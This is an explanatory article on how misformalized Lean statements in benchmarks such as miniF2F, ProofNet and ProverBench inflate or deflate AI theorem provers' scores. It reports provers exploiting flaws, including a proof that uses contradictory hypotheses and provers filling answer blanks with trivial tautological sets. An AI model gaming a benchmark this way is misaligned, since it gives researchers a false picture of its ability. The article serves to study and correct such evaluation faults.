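# How misformalized statements in Lean benchmarks distort the reported scores of AI theorem provers

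## What a score on a Lean benchmark certifies

Lean is a computer language for mathematics. A mathematician states a theorem and writes a proof in it, and the software accepts or rejects the proof. The check is done by a small core called the kernel, which does nothing else, according to the Lean Language Reference. The rest of Lean is large and has had bugs, but whatever it produces is supposed to pass the kernel's check before it counts, so mathematicians put a good deal of trust in a theorem that Lean has accepted.

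AI researchers like Lean because it checks proofs without a human marker. A prover is an AI system that tries to write a proof of a theorem stated in Lean. To compare provers, researchers run them on a benchmark, which is a fixed list of theorems, and publish the percentage that each prover proves. Most provers write something different on every run, so researchers also state how many attempts the prover got. Pass@k is the percentage of problems solved when the prover gets k attempts at each, and one accepted proof is enough. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) reports that the early prover GPT-f solved 24.6% of the benchmark's test problems with one attempt at each, and 29.2% with eight.

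The miniF2F benchmark has 488 problems from school and undergraduate courses and from contests up to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Half of them, 244, form the test set. *ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) collected 371 exercises, mostly from undergraduate textbooks. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) collected 640 problems from the Putnam competition, the leading university mathematics contest in North America, and its Lean set has since grown to 672.

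Each entry in these benchmarks has an informal statement, which is the problem in ordinary mathematical English, and a formal statement, which is the Lean theorem the prover has to prove. People translated the informal statements into Lean fairly quickly. Zheng and his co-authors estimate that each problem took about 15 minutes to translate and half that to review. The harder Putnam problems took roughly 25 minutes to translate and 10 to review. A translation error that makes the formal statement differ from the informal one is called a misformalization.

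### From an English problem to a percentage

Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam competition, for example, is to prove that for all integers a and b that are at least 2, there are positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. The PutnamBench team translated this into a Lean theorem almost symbol for symbol. They then gave GPT-4 ten attempts at it, as they did for all the other problems in the benchmark.

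Lean accepted GPT-4's first attempt. GPT-4 chose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. All three are positive because a and b are at least 2, and (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 multiplies out to ab. GPT-4 left both routine checks to Lean's tactics, commands that fill in parts of a proof automatically. GPT-4 solved none of the other 639 problems, so Tsoukalas and colleagues reported a pass@10 of 1/640, or about 0.16%.

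There are five stages: English problem, formal statement, proof, kernel check, percentage. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, draw the same path and mark the kernel as its "trust boundary". The kernel establishes that this proof proves this formal statement. It has no access to the English, so a person had to read both the problem and the Lean theorem and judge whether they match. That is easy for the 1988 problem but much harder for a problem about infinite words or groups of order 312, as the examples below show. Errors can also occur after the proof is written, since the program that counts the successes may record one for a proof that the kernel never checked.

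The Lean Language Reference's section *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and describes increasingly strict checks of the proof's validity. The strictest uses a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in a sealed environment and compares the theorem it proves with a trusted copy. Even with this check, the manual lists human error in the trusted copy as a risk. A benchmark's formal statements serve as that trusted copy, so stricter proof checking cannot catch errors in translating a problem into Lean.

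### Unprovable, weakened and vacuous statements

An unprovable statement is a misformalized statement that has no proof, usually because it is false as written. Many arise from the way Lean does arithmetic. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and a subtraction that would go below zero returns 0. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* gives 8 − 20 = 0 as an example. Division of natural numbers drops the remainder, so 21 / 5 = 4, and dividing by zero returns 0. Lean's mathematical library similarly defines the square root of a negative real number as 0.

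Lean users have reasons for these conventions, odd as they look. In a December 2025 discussion in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jireh Loreaux acknowledged that people may misread such default values but argued that they are still worth having. As an example, he suggested trying to write 1 / ((2/3) + (4/5)) with a stricter division that accepts only divisors already known to be invertible, which makes even this small fraction tedious to write. He also correctly noted that the defaults do not lead to invalid proofs. However, they can lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem, or to a statement that nobody can prove.

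Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a case of the latter. A quantity P equals t² − 12t + 180, where t is a day from 1 to 6, and the problem is to find the day on which P is 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The formal statement declares t to be a natural number and asserts that P = 160 exactly when t = 2. But Lean evaluates 4 − 24 first and gets 0, because natural numbers can't be negative, so P is 180 on day 2. P is also 180 on every other day in the range, since t² is always smaller than 12t. The theorem is therefore false at t = 2, and no prover can prove it as stated. Declaring t an integer would repair it.

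A forgotten hypothesis can have the same effect without any odd arithmetic. One problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, asks for a proof that 997 points in the plane have at least 1991 distinct midpoints between pairs. An early version did not require the 997 points to be distinct, so they could all coincide and have only one midpoint.

Weakened statements are true but easier to prove than the intended problem. In Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO, a, b and c are the side lengths of a triangle. Contestants must prove that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) is never negative and determine when it equals zero. The formal statement in miniF2F contains only the inequality. Ammanamanchi and colleagues compare it with a fuller version that also requires a proof that the expression is zero exactly when a = b = c.

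The short version, which omits the equality case, is not much easier on paper, because a solution by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also gives the equality case with almost no extra work. The difference may be larger for an AI prover. Zheng and colleagues print a one-line proof in which GPT-f showed that a² + b² = 2 implies ab ≤ 1 by giving three squares to an automated tactic. A proof like this establishes the inequality but not when equality holds, so the prover would need a second argument for the full problem.

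Other omissions make the problem trivial. One ProofNet exercise is to show that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup (a kind of subgroup defined for a prime p) for some prime p dividing 312. A student would count the possible subgroups for p = 13 and find that there can be only one. The formal statement, which Azerbayev and colleagues use as the sample in their paper's opening illustration, does not require p to be prime or to divide 312. A prover can therefore choose p = 1, as the 2026 audit points out. The subgroup then has one element and is normal in any group, so the proof does not depend on the group having 312 elements.

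It is hard to say which weakened statements are faulty, because some weakening is deliberate. A problem of the form "find all x such that..." is not a theorem until someone supplies the answer. The miniF2F team wrote the answer into the formal statement and acknowledged that proving a given answer correct is sometimes much easier than finding it. PutnamBench keeps the answer in a separate definition, so researchers can either give it to the prover or make the prover find it. Around 60% of Putnam problems need such an answer. An auditor who counts every supplied answer as a fault will report far more faulty statements than one who accepts the practice.

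A vacuous statement has hypotheses that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem is provable whatever its conclusion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found their example in an earlier version of CombiBench. The problem, from the 2011 IMO shortlist, concerns an infinite periodic word W in the letters a and b, whose minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ for a positive integer n. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all occur in W, and the task is to prove that at least n ubiquitous words exist.

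In the formal statement, N is a period of W if shifting the word by N places leaves it unchanged, that is, if W(z + N) = W(z) at every position z. To express that N is the minimal period, the translator added the hypothesis that no natural number N′ smaller than N is a period. Zero is a natural number, and it is smaller than N because n is at least 1, which makes 2ⁿ at least 2 and N at least 3. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 is not a period of W. But shifting a word by 0 places always leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period. The desired conclusion follows from this contradiction in one more step. The audit includes a model-generated proof that takes this route without using the concept of a ubiquitous word. The kernel correctly accepts this proof. Requiring 0 < N′ < N fixes the statement, and CombiBench has since corrected the problem.

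Software can confirm some of these faults. A counterexample such as t = 2 proves a statement false, and deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses proves it vacuous. The kernel can check both. No comparable test exists for a weakened statement, which is a true and sensible theorem, so someone has to compare it with the original English. Automated audits will therefore tend to undercount weakened statements.

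### How the faults move the score

If u of a benchmark's N problems are unprovable, a prover can score at most (N − u)/N unless it exploits a fault in the checking software. On miniF2F's test set of 244 problems, each unprovable statement lowers the maximum score by 1/244, or about 0.41 percentage points. Ten of them would lower it to 95.9%.

The damage to a particular prover's score is usually smaller than u/N, because the prover might have failed some of those problems anyway. Let v be the number of unprovable statements that it would solve after repair. In the other direction, let w be the number of weakened and vacuous statements that it solves now but would fail in their intended form. If it currently solves s problems, then on a corrected release (a version of the benchmark with the faulty statements repaired) it would score

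(s − w + v)/N.

The reported score is too high when w is larger than v and too low when v is larger. When they are equal, the errors cancel out in the total.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 244 problems, ten are unprovable and twenty are weakened. Prover A solves 183, or 75%. After the statements are repaired, it loses six of the weakened problems and gains six of the formerly unprovable ones, so it still scores 75%, although twelve individual results have changed. Prover B was tied with Prover A at 183 before the repair, but it had relied more on the weakened problems. It loses twelve and gains two, which lowers its score to 173, or 70.9%. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, observed both losses and gains when they corrected miniF2F, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues observed both on smaller sets of repaired problems.

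The score also depends on the number of attempts. If a prover has probability p of proving a given statement in one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For an unprovable statement, p is zero, so more tries don't help. For a vacuous statement, p is the chance of finding the contradiction. A prover that finds it once in fifty tries will solve the problem 2% of the time at pass@1, about 48% of the time at pass@32 and over 92% of the time at pass@128. Extra attempts help with hard but faithful problems in the same way, so the percentage alone doesn't show which kind the prover solved.

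As provers improve, the error should also shift from raising their scores to lowering them. A weak prover gains from the easy versions and loses little to the unprovable ones, most of which it would have failed even if they had been stated correctly. A prover strong enough to solve every intended problem gains nothing from weakening, since w is then zero, and it loses the full u/N. Faulty statements thus tend to narrow the gap between the scores of weak and strong provers.

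A score near 100% also gives information about the benchmark itself. Logical Intelligence, on its page *Aleph prover* (2026), reports that its system has solved all 672 of PutnamBench's Lean problems, which put it first on the leaderboard as of August 25, 2026. If the kernel accepted a proof of every one, then u was zero in the version of the benchmark that the system used. The result doesn't show how many of the 672 statements were weakened or vacuous, because those have proofs too.

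## miniF2F: what changed when its statements were corrected

A miniF2F score depends on which copy of the benchmark the researchers used. Zheng and his co-authors published the original in 2021, with its Lean statements in Lean 3, and other groups then copied it and changed parts. For example, *LeanDojo* (2023) reports that the prover ReProver scored 26.5% at pass@1 on one revision of Meta's copy.

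Lean 4 later replaced Lean 3 and could not run the old statements, so several groups made their own translations. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one with its DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and *Compile to Compress* still used it for testing in April 2026. The user rahul3613 made another, *miniF2F-lean4*. Harmonic, a company that builds provers, cleaned up its own version and changed which problems belong to the test set. Google DeepMind keeps a fork of Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. DeepMind removed every statement it knew to be false and strengthened many others to match the English, and it evaluates its prover AlphaProof on the result.

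Many of the 2025 scores come from a version of miniF2F by Numina, a non-profit that built Kimina-Prover with the company Moonshot AI. The team started from DeepSeek's translation and repaired a few unprovable statements. In a discussion thread on the release, *Kimina Prover Preview* (Baksys, 2025), the researcher Jason Rute asked which miniF2F the team had used. Junqi Liu of the team replied that they had fixed five wrong problems, and Ospanov and colleagues give the same number.

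The team's paper, *Kimina-Prover Preview* (Wang, Unsal and colleagues, 2025), reports 80.7% at pass@8192 but does not state outright whether that score is for the repaired statements. Liu's reply suggests that it is, since Rute had asked about the version used for testing. In that case, the repairs added at most five solved problems, or 2.0 percentage points, to the score. The paper also mentions removing the contest problems, which make up about a third of the test set, so Rute wondered whether the team had left them out of testing. Jia Li, another team member, explained that they had removed those problems from the training data and tested on all 244.

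### Rute's guess about the direction of the error

In May 2025, after outside users had found faults in some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs, Rute wrote DeepSeek a list of requests, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025). He complained of "far too many versions of MiniF2F" and saw no right choice among them. Numina's had the best published results but still contained many false and vacuous statements. Harmonic's was the cleanest, and he thought the company had privately proved every problem in it, but nobody else used it and its test set was different. Rute asked DeepSeek not to make another version without building consensus first. A few hours later, Justin Asher posted a copy of Harmonic's version with the original test set.

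He also guessed that a prover's score could go up on a corrected version, because he suspected that false statements outnumbered vacuous ones.

### What the 2025 audit found

Ospanov and colleagues tested this in November 2025, although that was not their main purpose. They treated miniF2F as a contest in which a proof earns credit only if it answers the problem as set. Applying that standard, they changed more than 300 of the 488 formal statements. They found 16 unprovable statements, 13 of them in the test set. Weakened statements were much more common. In the test set, they classed 40 as "simplified" and another 45 as "excessively simplified", meaning the goal had changed significantly. They also wrote a Lean proof for every statement in their corrected releases, so none of those statements is unprovable.

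In one of the unprovable statements, the goal is to show that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 if r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3. On paper, cubing the given equation leads to r + 1/r = 18, and cubing again leads to r³ + 1/r³ = 18³ − 3 × 18 = 5778. But the Lean theorem lets r be any real number, and Lean's library defines a fractional power of a negative number as the real part of a complex root, so the "cube root" of −8 is 1, not −2.

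If r is negative and s is the ordinary cube root of −r, then Lean's r^(1/3) equals s/2. The hypothesis becomes s/2 + 2/s = 3, which has the solutions s = 3 ± √5. Both give a negative r that satisfies the hypothesis, but r³ + 1/r³ is then negative, so it can't equal 5778. The auditors proved in Lean that the old theorem fails. Their releases define a root function that agrees with school mathematics, and Kimina-Prover proved the corrected theorem.

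The problem mathd_algebra_31 is an example of a weakened statement. The problem is to find x when the infinite nested root √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) equals 9, and the answer is 72. The old theorem describes a sequence in which each term is the square root of the sum of x and the previous term, and assumes that the sequence converges to 9. Its conclusion is 9 = √(x + 9), while the corrected theorem's is x = 72. This is a mild case, since both versions require the argument about limits, which is the harder part. The old one only leaves out the final step, squaring both sides and subtracting 9.

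One of the excessively simplified statements is a problem about the distance between the two points where y = x² meets x + y = 1. The old theorem supplied the coordinates as four separate numbers and assumed that the two points had different x-coordinates. The new theorem gives the prover two sets of points in the plane, and the prover has to work out that they meet in two different places.

Some of the other corrections are more debatable. A 1990 contest problem asks for the positive solution of

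1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0.

The old theorem assumed that the three denominators were not zero. The auditors deleted these assumptions because the English doesn't mention them, but a contestant who sees a fraction takes a nonzero denominator for granted. Lean allows division by zero, so the prover now has to rule out the three cases where a denominator is zero.

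In a 2021 problem, only the notation for logarithms changed. The old theorem wrote log₂ 80 as log 80 / log 2, while the new one uses Lean's function for logarithms to a given base, which Lean's library defines as that same quotient. The auditors tried three provers on the new version, and all three failed. The mathematics was no harder, so part of the drop in scores after correction probably comes from unfamiliar notation. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) gives some similar evidence. When its team systematically altered every test statement, more of the failures were on easier kinds of problem. The comparison is loose because it compares problems that all four provers failed before the change with problems that at least one failed afterwards.

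### Two corrected releases

The audit produced two new versions. In miniF2F-v2s ("simplified"), the formal and informal statements match, so if the Lean theorem includes the answer, the English does too. In miniF2F-v2c ("competition"), problems from the IMO and the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) use their original contest wording, and the prover has to find the answer as well as prove it.

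For example, one AMC problem asks for the largest value of AMC + AM + MC + AC when A, M and C are nonnegative integers that add up to 12. In the old version, the prover only has to show that the expression never exceeds 112. In v2c, the theorem is that the largest value is 62, 72, 92, 102 or 112. The prover has to pick one and prove it, which includes showing that some A, M and C reach it.

The new releases still contain small errors. As printed in the paper, the v2c version of the logarithm problem has the answer choices 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32 in Lean, but the English version has a different list that includes 0 and 1. The correct answer, 2, is on both lists, so the theorem is still provable.

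### Scores before and after

Ospanov and colleagues ran five provers on the old test set (v1) and on both corrected ones, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Prover | v1 | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
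| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Every score fell, by 5 to 10 points on v2s and by another 2 to 4 on v2c. Rute had guessed they would rise. He may still have been right that false statements outnumber vacuous ones, since the audit doesn't count vacuous statements separately. But he left out the weakened statements, and the test set has 85 of those compared with 13 unprovable ones.

The paper also reports how many problems each prover solved in each group, so the change from v1 to v2s can be broken down by group. The totals below are the percentages converted to whole problems, and the "other" column is the remainder, assuming the groups don't overlap.

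| Prover | Solved on v1 | Formerly unprovable | Simplified | Excessively simplified | Other | Solved on v2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 122 | +4 | −6 | −11 | −9 | 100 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 142 | +4 | −6 | −20 | −2 | 118 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 159 | +5 | −6 | −9 | −5 | 144 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 179 | +5 | −7 | −10 | −1 | 166 |
| Goedel-V2 | 200 | +8 | −4 | −6 | −17 | 181 |

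DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solves 13 fewer problems after the corrections. It gains five whose original statements were unprovable and loses 17 whose original statements were too easy, which together explain 12 of the 13.

The same sum explains very little of Goedel-V2's fall. It gains eight problems and loses ten in the three groups, a net loss of two, but its total drops by 19. The other 17 come from the 146 problems that the auditors did not class as unprovable or simplified. The auditors did reword many of these, since the three groups account for only 185 of the 300 or more statements they changed across the whole benchmark. Goedel-V2 may be unusually sensitive to the rewording. But DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B lost only one problem on the same 146, so the new wording can't be much harder in general. The set-up may also have differed, since the paper gives the Lean version for the other four provers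 but not for Goedel-V2. Until someone explains those 17 problems, it would be unwise to treat Goedel-V2's drop as a measure of how much it relied on weakened statements.

Whether scores rise or fall also depends on which statements are corrected. If the auditors had repaired only the 13 unprovable statements, which is closer to what the Kimina team did, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B would have solved 184 problems (75.4%) and Goedel-V2 would have solved 208 (85.2%). Rute's guess holds for that kind of correction, because repairing an unprovable statement cannot lower a score.

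The five provers rank in the same order on all three versions. From v1 to v2s, the gap between DeepSeek's older and newer provers widens from 23.4 points to 27.1, and the gap between the two Goedel provers widens from 23.8 to 25.8. The weaker provers' scores depended more on excessively simplified statements. Goedel-Prover-SFT failed on 20 of the 33 it had solved once they were corrected, while Goedel-V2 failed on 6 of 42. The faults in v1 therefore raised all five scores but made the progress between generations look smaller.

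The drop on excessively simplified statements is steeper in miniF2F's validation half than in its test half. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from proving 29 of 36 validation statements to 17, and Goedel-V2 went from 31 to 19. The auditors point out that researchers often reuse validation problems for training. The provers may therefore have learned the old statements.

### Starting from the English problem

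Contest problems are written in ordinary language rather than Lean, so Ospanov and colleagues also ran a test that started from the English statements. An AI system called an autoformalizer translated each problem into Lean, and a prover then tried to prove the translation. Under strict marking, a proof got no credit if the translation oversimplified the problem.

The abstract by Ospanov and colleagues says that the best accuracy rose from 40% on the original miniF2F to 70% on the corrected one. These figures belong to different provers. The 40% is DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score and the 70% is Goedel-V2's. With the same autoformalizer, Goedel-V2 went from 49.2% on v1 to 69.7% on v2s, a gain of about 20 points rather than 30. (The abstract also gives a figure of about 36% for v1, close to what the Kimina prover achieved.)

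Most of that gain comes from strict marking, which excludes proofs of oversimplified translations. If those proofs count, Goedel-V2 scores 77.5% on v1 and 74.2% on v2s. Strict marking excludes more than a third of its accepted proofs on v1 but about one in sixteen on v2s, because the clearer English in v2s led to fewer oversimplified translations.

The experiment also shows why people still have to check translations. An AI judge accepted 97.5% of the autoformalizer Herald's translations of the v1 test set, while Lean experts accepted 62.7%.

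### Withholding the answer

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, went further than v2c. Their version, MiniF2F-Hard, leaves the answer blank in nearly 200 of the 244 test problems, so the prover has to find the answer and then prove it is right. They also repaired about 15 misformalizations, far fewer than the 300 or more changes in the 2025 audit, though Lean experts did the work in both cases. Eight of the original statements ignored whether a maximum or minimum could be reached. Another, from the 1962 IMO, required a proof that every solution lies in a certain range but not that every number in the range is a solution.

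Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 215 problems on the usual version, where the statements include the answers, and 57 when the answers were left blank. Liu and colleagues then had a general language model, GPT-OSS-120B, work out each answer in English and write it into the theorem before the prover started. With this step, the prover solved 201 problems, or 204 when GPT-OSS-120B did not check its work.

Provers solved between 11 and 158 fewer problems when the statements didn't give away the answer, depending on whether a language model helped by finding it. The model found every answer correctly, so wrong answers can't explain the 11 to 14 problems lost even with its help. Those losses more likely come from the stricter statements or from errors in rewriting them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen the problems and their answers in training. For a system that includes a strong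 general model, supplying the answers to miniF2F problems seems to make little difference.

Blanks also create a new way to cheat. If the task is to find all x that satisfy some condition, a prover can fill in "the set of all x that satisfy the condition", and the proof then takes one step. Liu and colleagues often saw such tricks and had to exclude those proofs by hand. Some problems in v2c have the same sort of blank, so its scores need the same check.

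### The best scores and the 94.7% limit

With 13 unprovable statements in the test set, a prover can validly solve at most 231 of the 244 problems in v1 as audited, or 94.7%. The best published scores are well above that. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a July survey, reports that Seed-Prover solved 243. *MechMath* (2026) reports 242, as does *Goedel-Architect* (2026) at pass@1. The Goedel-Architect system proved the last two with extra attempts and guidance from natural-language proofs.

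These systems must therefore have used versions in which someone had repaired most or all of the 13 statements. Seed-Prover's version can contain at most one unprovable statement, and Goedel-Architect's can contain none. The exact versions are harder to identify. *Goedel-Architect* cites the 2021 paper for its test set, but that paper predates all the Lean 4 translations. The survey warns against comparing miniF2F scores directly when the formal statements, library versions or computing budgets differ.

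The problem is worse for scores just below the limit. *MechMath* lists Goedel-Prover-V2-32B at 92.6%, or 226 problems. That score means 18 failures on a fully repaired version, but on v1 as audited it would mean only five failures among the provable problems. Strong provers also differ on few problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* compared four and found that they all solved the same 83.2% of the test set, which leaves 41 problems on which they could differ. On v1 as audited, 13 of those 41 would be unprovable.

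## ProofNet and later audits: how common the errors are

ProofNet's statements were revised before miniF2F's, and for a different reason. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested autoformalizers, partly by trying to prove that a system's Lean translation is equivalent to ProofNet's formal statement. If ProofNet's statement is wrong, a correct translation fails this test.

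They started from two Lean 4 copies of the benchmark, both direct translations of the Lean 3 original with few changes. They then did three rounds of checks. In each round, they first read every statement. Next they ran DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on the benchmark and read its proofs, looking for flaws they had missed that the proofs relied on. Finally they used software to search for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses.

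Researchers auditing ProofNet found mistakes in 118 of its 371 entries, or 31.8%, and published the repaired benchmark as ProofNet#. The total combines all kinds of mistakes, so it doesn't show whether they made ProofNet scores too high or too low.

One exercise is to prove that

(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)² ≤ (1·a₁² + 2·a₂² + … + n·aₙ²)(b₁²/1 + b₂²/2 + … + bₙ²/n).

Lean numbers the entries of such a list from 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the formal statement counts from 0 to n − 1, while the exercise counts from 1 to n. When n is 1, the only weight is therefore 0, which makes the right-hand side 0. Setting both numbers to 1 then turns the theorem into 1 ≤ 0, which is false.

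Another exercise, from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook, shows that a fault can be debatable. Given a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V, the student has to find a subspace U that T maps onto its whole range and that shares only the zero vector with T's null space. The formal statement omits "finite-dimensional", which makes it more general than the exercise. It is still true, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, even in infinite dimensions, and any complement of the null space will do for U. The hypothesis is therefore not essential, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it that.

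They also describe missing hypotheses as making a theorem easier, but removing a hypothesis usually makes a theorem harder to prove and may make it false. The statement about a group of order 312 became trivial because the missing conditions on p belonged to the conclusion, where the prover chooses p.

### What software can certify

Reading 371 statements three times is slow, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried to automate part of it with checkers, programs that search a Lean statement for risky operations. For each subtraction a − b of natural numbers, a checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is at most a, and gives a warning only if it fails. Other checkers do the same for divisors that might be zero and for square roots and logarithms whose arguments might be out of range.

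A problem in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems from school to undergraduate level, shows the kind of error the subtraction checker is meant to catch. The problem defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N also contains 1, so M is strictly contained in N. But the formal statement uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0, so b² − 4b becomes 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3. N then contains neither 1 nor 2, and is strictly contained in M instead.

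The audit counts findings from a few checkers as certified, rather than as warnings. One checker tests small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, for a counterexample. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. A third looks for axioms, which are statements declared in a file that Lean accepts without proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran the checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them certified.

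| Benchmark | Entries | Warnings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| FormalMath-Lite | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet# | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F (seven versions) | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution against dividing the 4,833 warnings by the 10,318 entries and concluding that nearly half of all formal statements are faulty. MiniF2F appears seven times, and two of the seven versions contain the same statements split differently into test and validation sets. FormalMath-Lite is a subset of FormalMath. One statement can also set off several warnings, which is why ProverBench has more warnings than problems.

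Many warnings are false alarms as well. The auditors checked 55 of ProverBench's by hand and found that 13 were wrong, usually because the statement ruled out the bad case in a form that the checker didn't recognize. For example, a variable may belong to a type that contains only positive numbers. They then had language models review the warnings, and GPT-5.2 cut ProverBench's from 427 to 277 without losing any that they knew to be real. (The table has 370 for the same benchmark, so the checkers probably changed between runs.)

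ProofNet is the only benchmark where the certified count can be compared with a careful human review. The checkers certified 5 defects in DeepSeek's Lean 4 copy, one of the two that Poiroux and colleagues had corrected, while the human review found 118 faulty entries. The warnings are no better a guide, since they fell only from 82 to 67 after the repairs. So 398 can't be taken as even a rough count of the faults in these benchmarks.

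The audit also lists three counterexamples in each of the two corrected miniF2F releases. This is puzzling because Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe those releases as repaired statements with proofs, and a theorem proved in Lean cannot have a counterexample. Either the two teams used different copies or some of the audit's certificates don't refute the whole theorem.

### ProverBench and its axioms

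DeepSeek published ProverBench alongside DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It has 15 problems from recent editions of the AIME, an American school contest, and 310 from textbooks and tutorials. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398 certified defects, and 199 of those 208 are added axioms.

An axiom is dangerous if it states the theorem to be proved, because the prover can simply cite it. Many of the axioms are probably milder. The audit's sample axiom states that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1. This is true, since −a/(1 + a) equals 1/(1 + a) − 1, so the axiom only saves the prover a line of algebra. A file can also contain several axioms, so the 199 axioms may affect fewer than 199 problems.

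ProverBench has ordinary mistakes as well. The English version of one problem gives the general integer solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting u turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the left-hand side should be u + x√3. The Lean version copies this error and adds two more by not defining u and by requiring the formula to hold for every n. With x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0, the theorem's conclusion becomes 0 = 1.

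### Two tests of the effect on scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with certified defects from four datasets to see how such faults affect scores. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. They solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Both provers still failed on most of the 20, so those problems were probably too hard for them anyway.

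The other test compared ProofNet with ProofNet#. Pass rates fell on the corrected version. The auditors attribute this to the repair of weakened statements but don't say how large the drop was. Some of it may have another cause, because ProofNet# also rewrote some statements that were already correct. In one exercise, the original wrote out "perfect" sets as closed sets equal to their own set of cluster points, while ProofNet# uses the library's definition. The two are mathematically equivalent, but in Lean a prover has to prove this before it can replace one with the other.

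### Language models as auditors

Checkers can't compare a theorem with its English original, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also used language models for that. They collected 92 problems with known faults, mostly from user reports and from differences between old and corrected releases. For each problem, they asked a model six questions, one per type of error.

The models flagged 80% to 91% of the real errors (recall), but only 20% to 30% of their flags were correct (precision), so a person using them would have to dismiss most flags. They did best on missing conditions and wrong definitions, and worst on translations that combined the right elements incorrectly.

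The scoring was strict. When asked about one type of fault, a model had to answer "no" if the statement's only fault was of another type, so reporting a real fault as the wrong type counted as a false alarm. The human labels weren't perfect either. In the instructions for the models, the auditors present as correctly translated an exercise stating that a subspace U of V is all of V exactly when only the zero vector is perpendicular to U. The Lean version is false because it omits the essential assumption that V is finite-dimensional. For example, let V be the sequences whose squares have a finite sum, and U those with finitely many nonzero terms. Only the zero sequence is perpendicular to all of U, but U is not all of V.

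### Statements that experts had already checked

Newer models have since audited much more careful formalizations. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months stating the main theorems of 50 recent research papers in Lean by hand. The team, which included mathematicians from a range of fields with Lean experience, reviewed each statement in depth for missing hypotheses and bad edge cases. They then had Claude Fable 5 audit every file, followed by GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 again. The models had the original paper and could test a statement by trying to prove or disprove special cases.

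The models found formalization mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements, or 22%. That is a high rate for statements that specialists had written and reviewed, especially since 36 of the 50 needed only definitions already in Lean's library. Browning and colleagues checked the findings and fixed the mistakes before release. They don't say how many false alarms they dismissed, so the result can't be compared with the precision figures above.

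In seven other cases, the published theorem was false because it omitted an assumption. Most of the omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a probability from above by an expression with a factor of log ℓ. When ℓ = 1 the bound is 0, but the probability is always positive, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. A specialist would assume this without thinking, but a faithful Lean translation of the printed theorem is unprovable, and comparing it with the English won't reveal the problem.

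By October 2, 2026, provers had proved 40 of the 50 statements, and nobody had found another misformalization. The proofs show that those 40 statements are true, but some could still be weaker than intended.

Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of mostly open problems, is harder to check because most of its statements have no known proof to test them against. Browning and colleagues report that it had 3,604 statements on the same date and had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, but it isn't an error rate either, because a single fix may cover several statements and no one knows how many faults remain.

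### Erdős Problem 124

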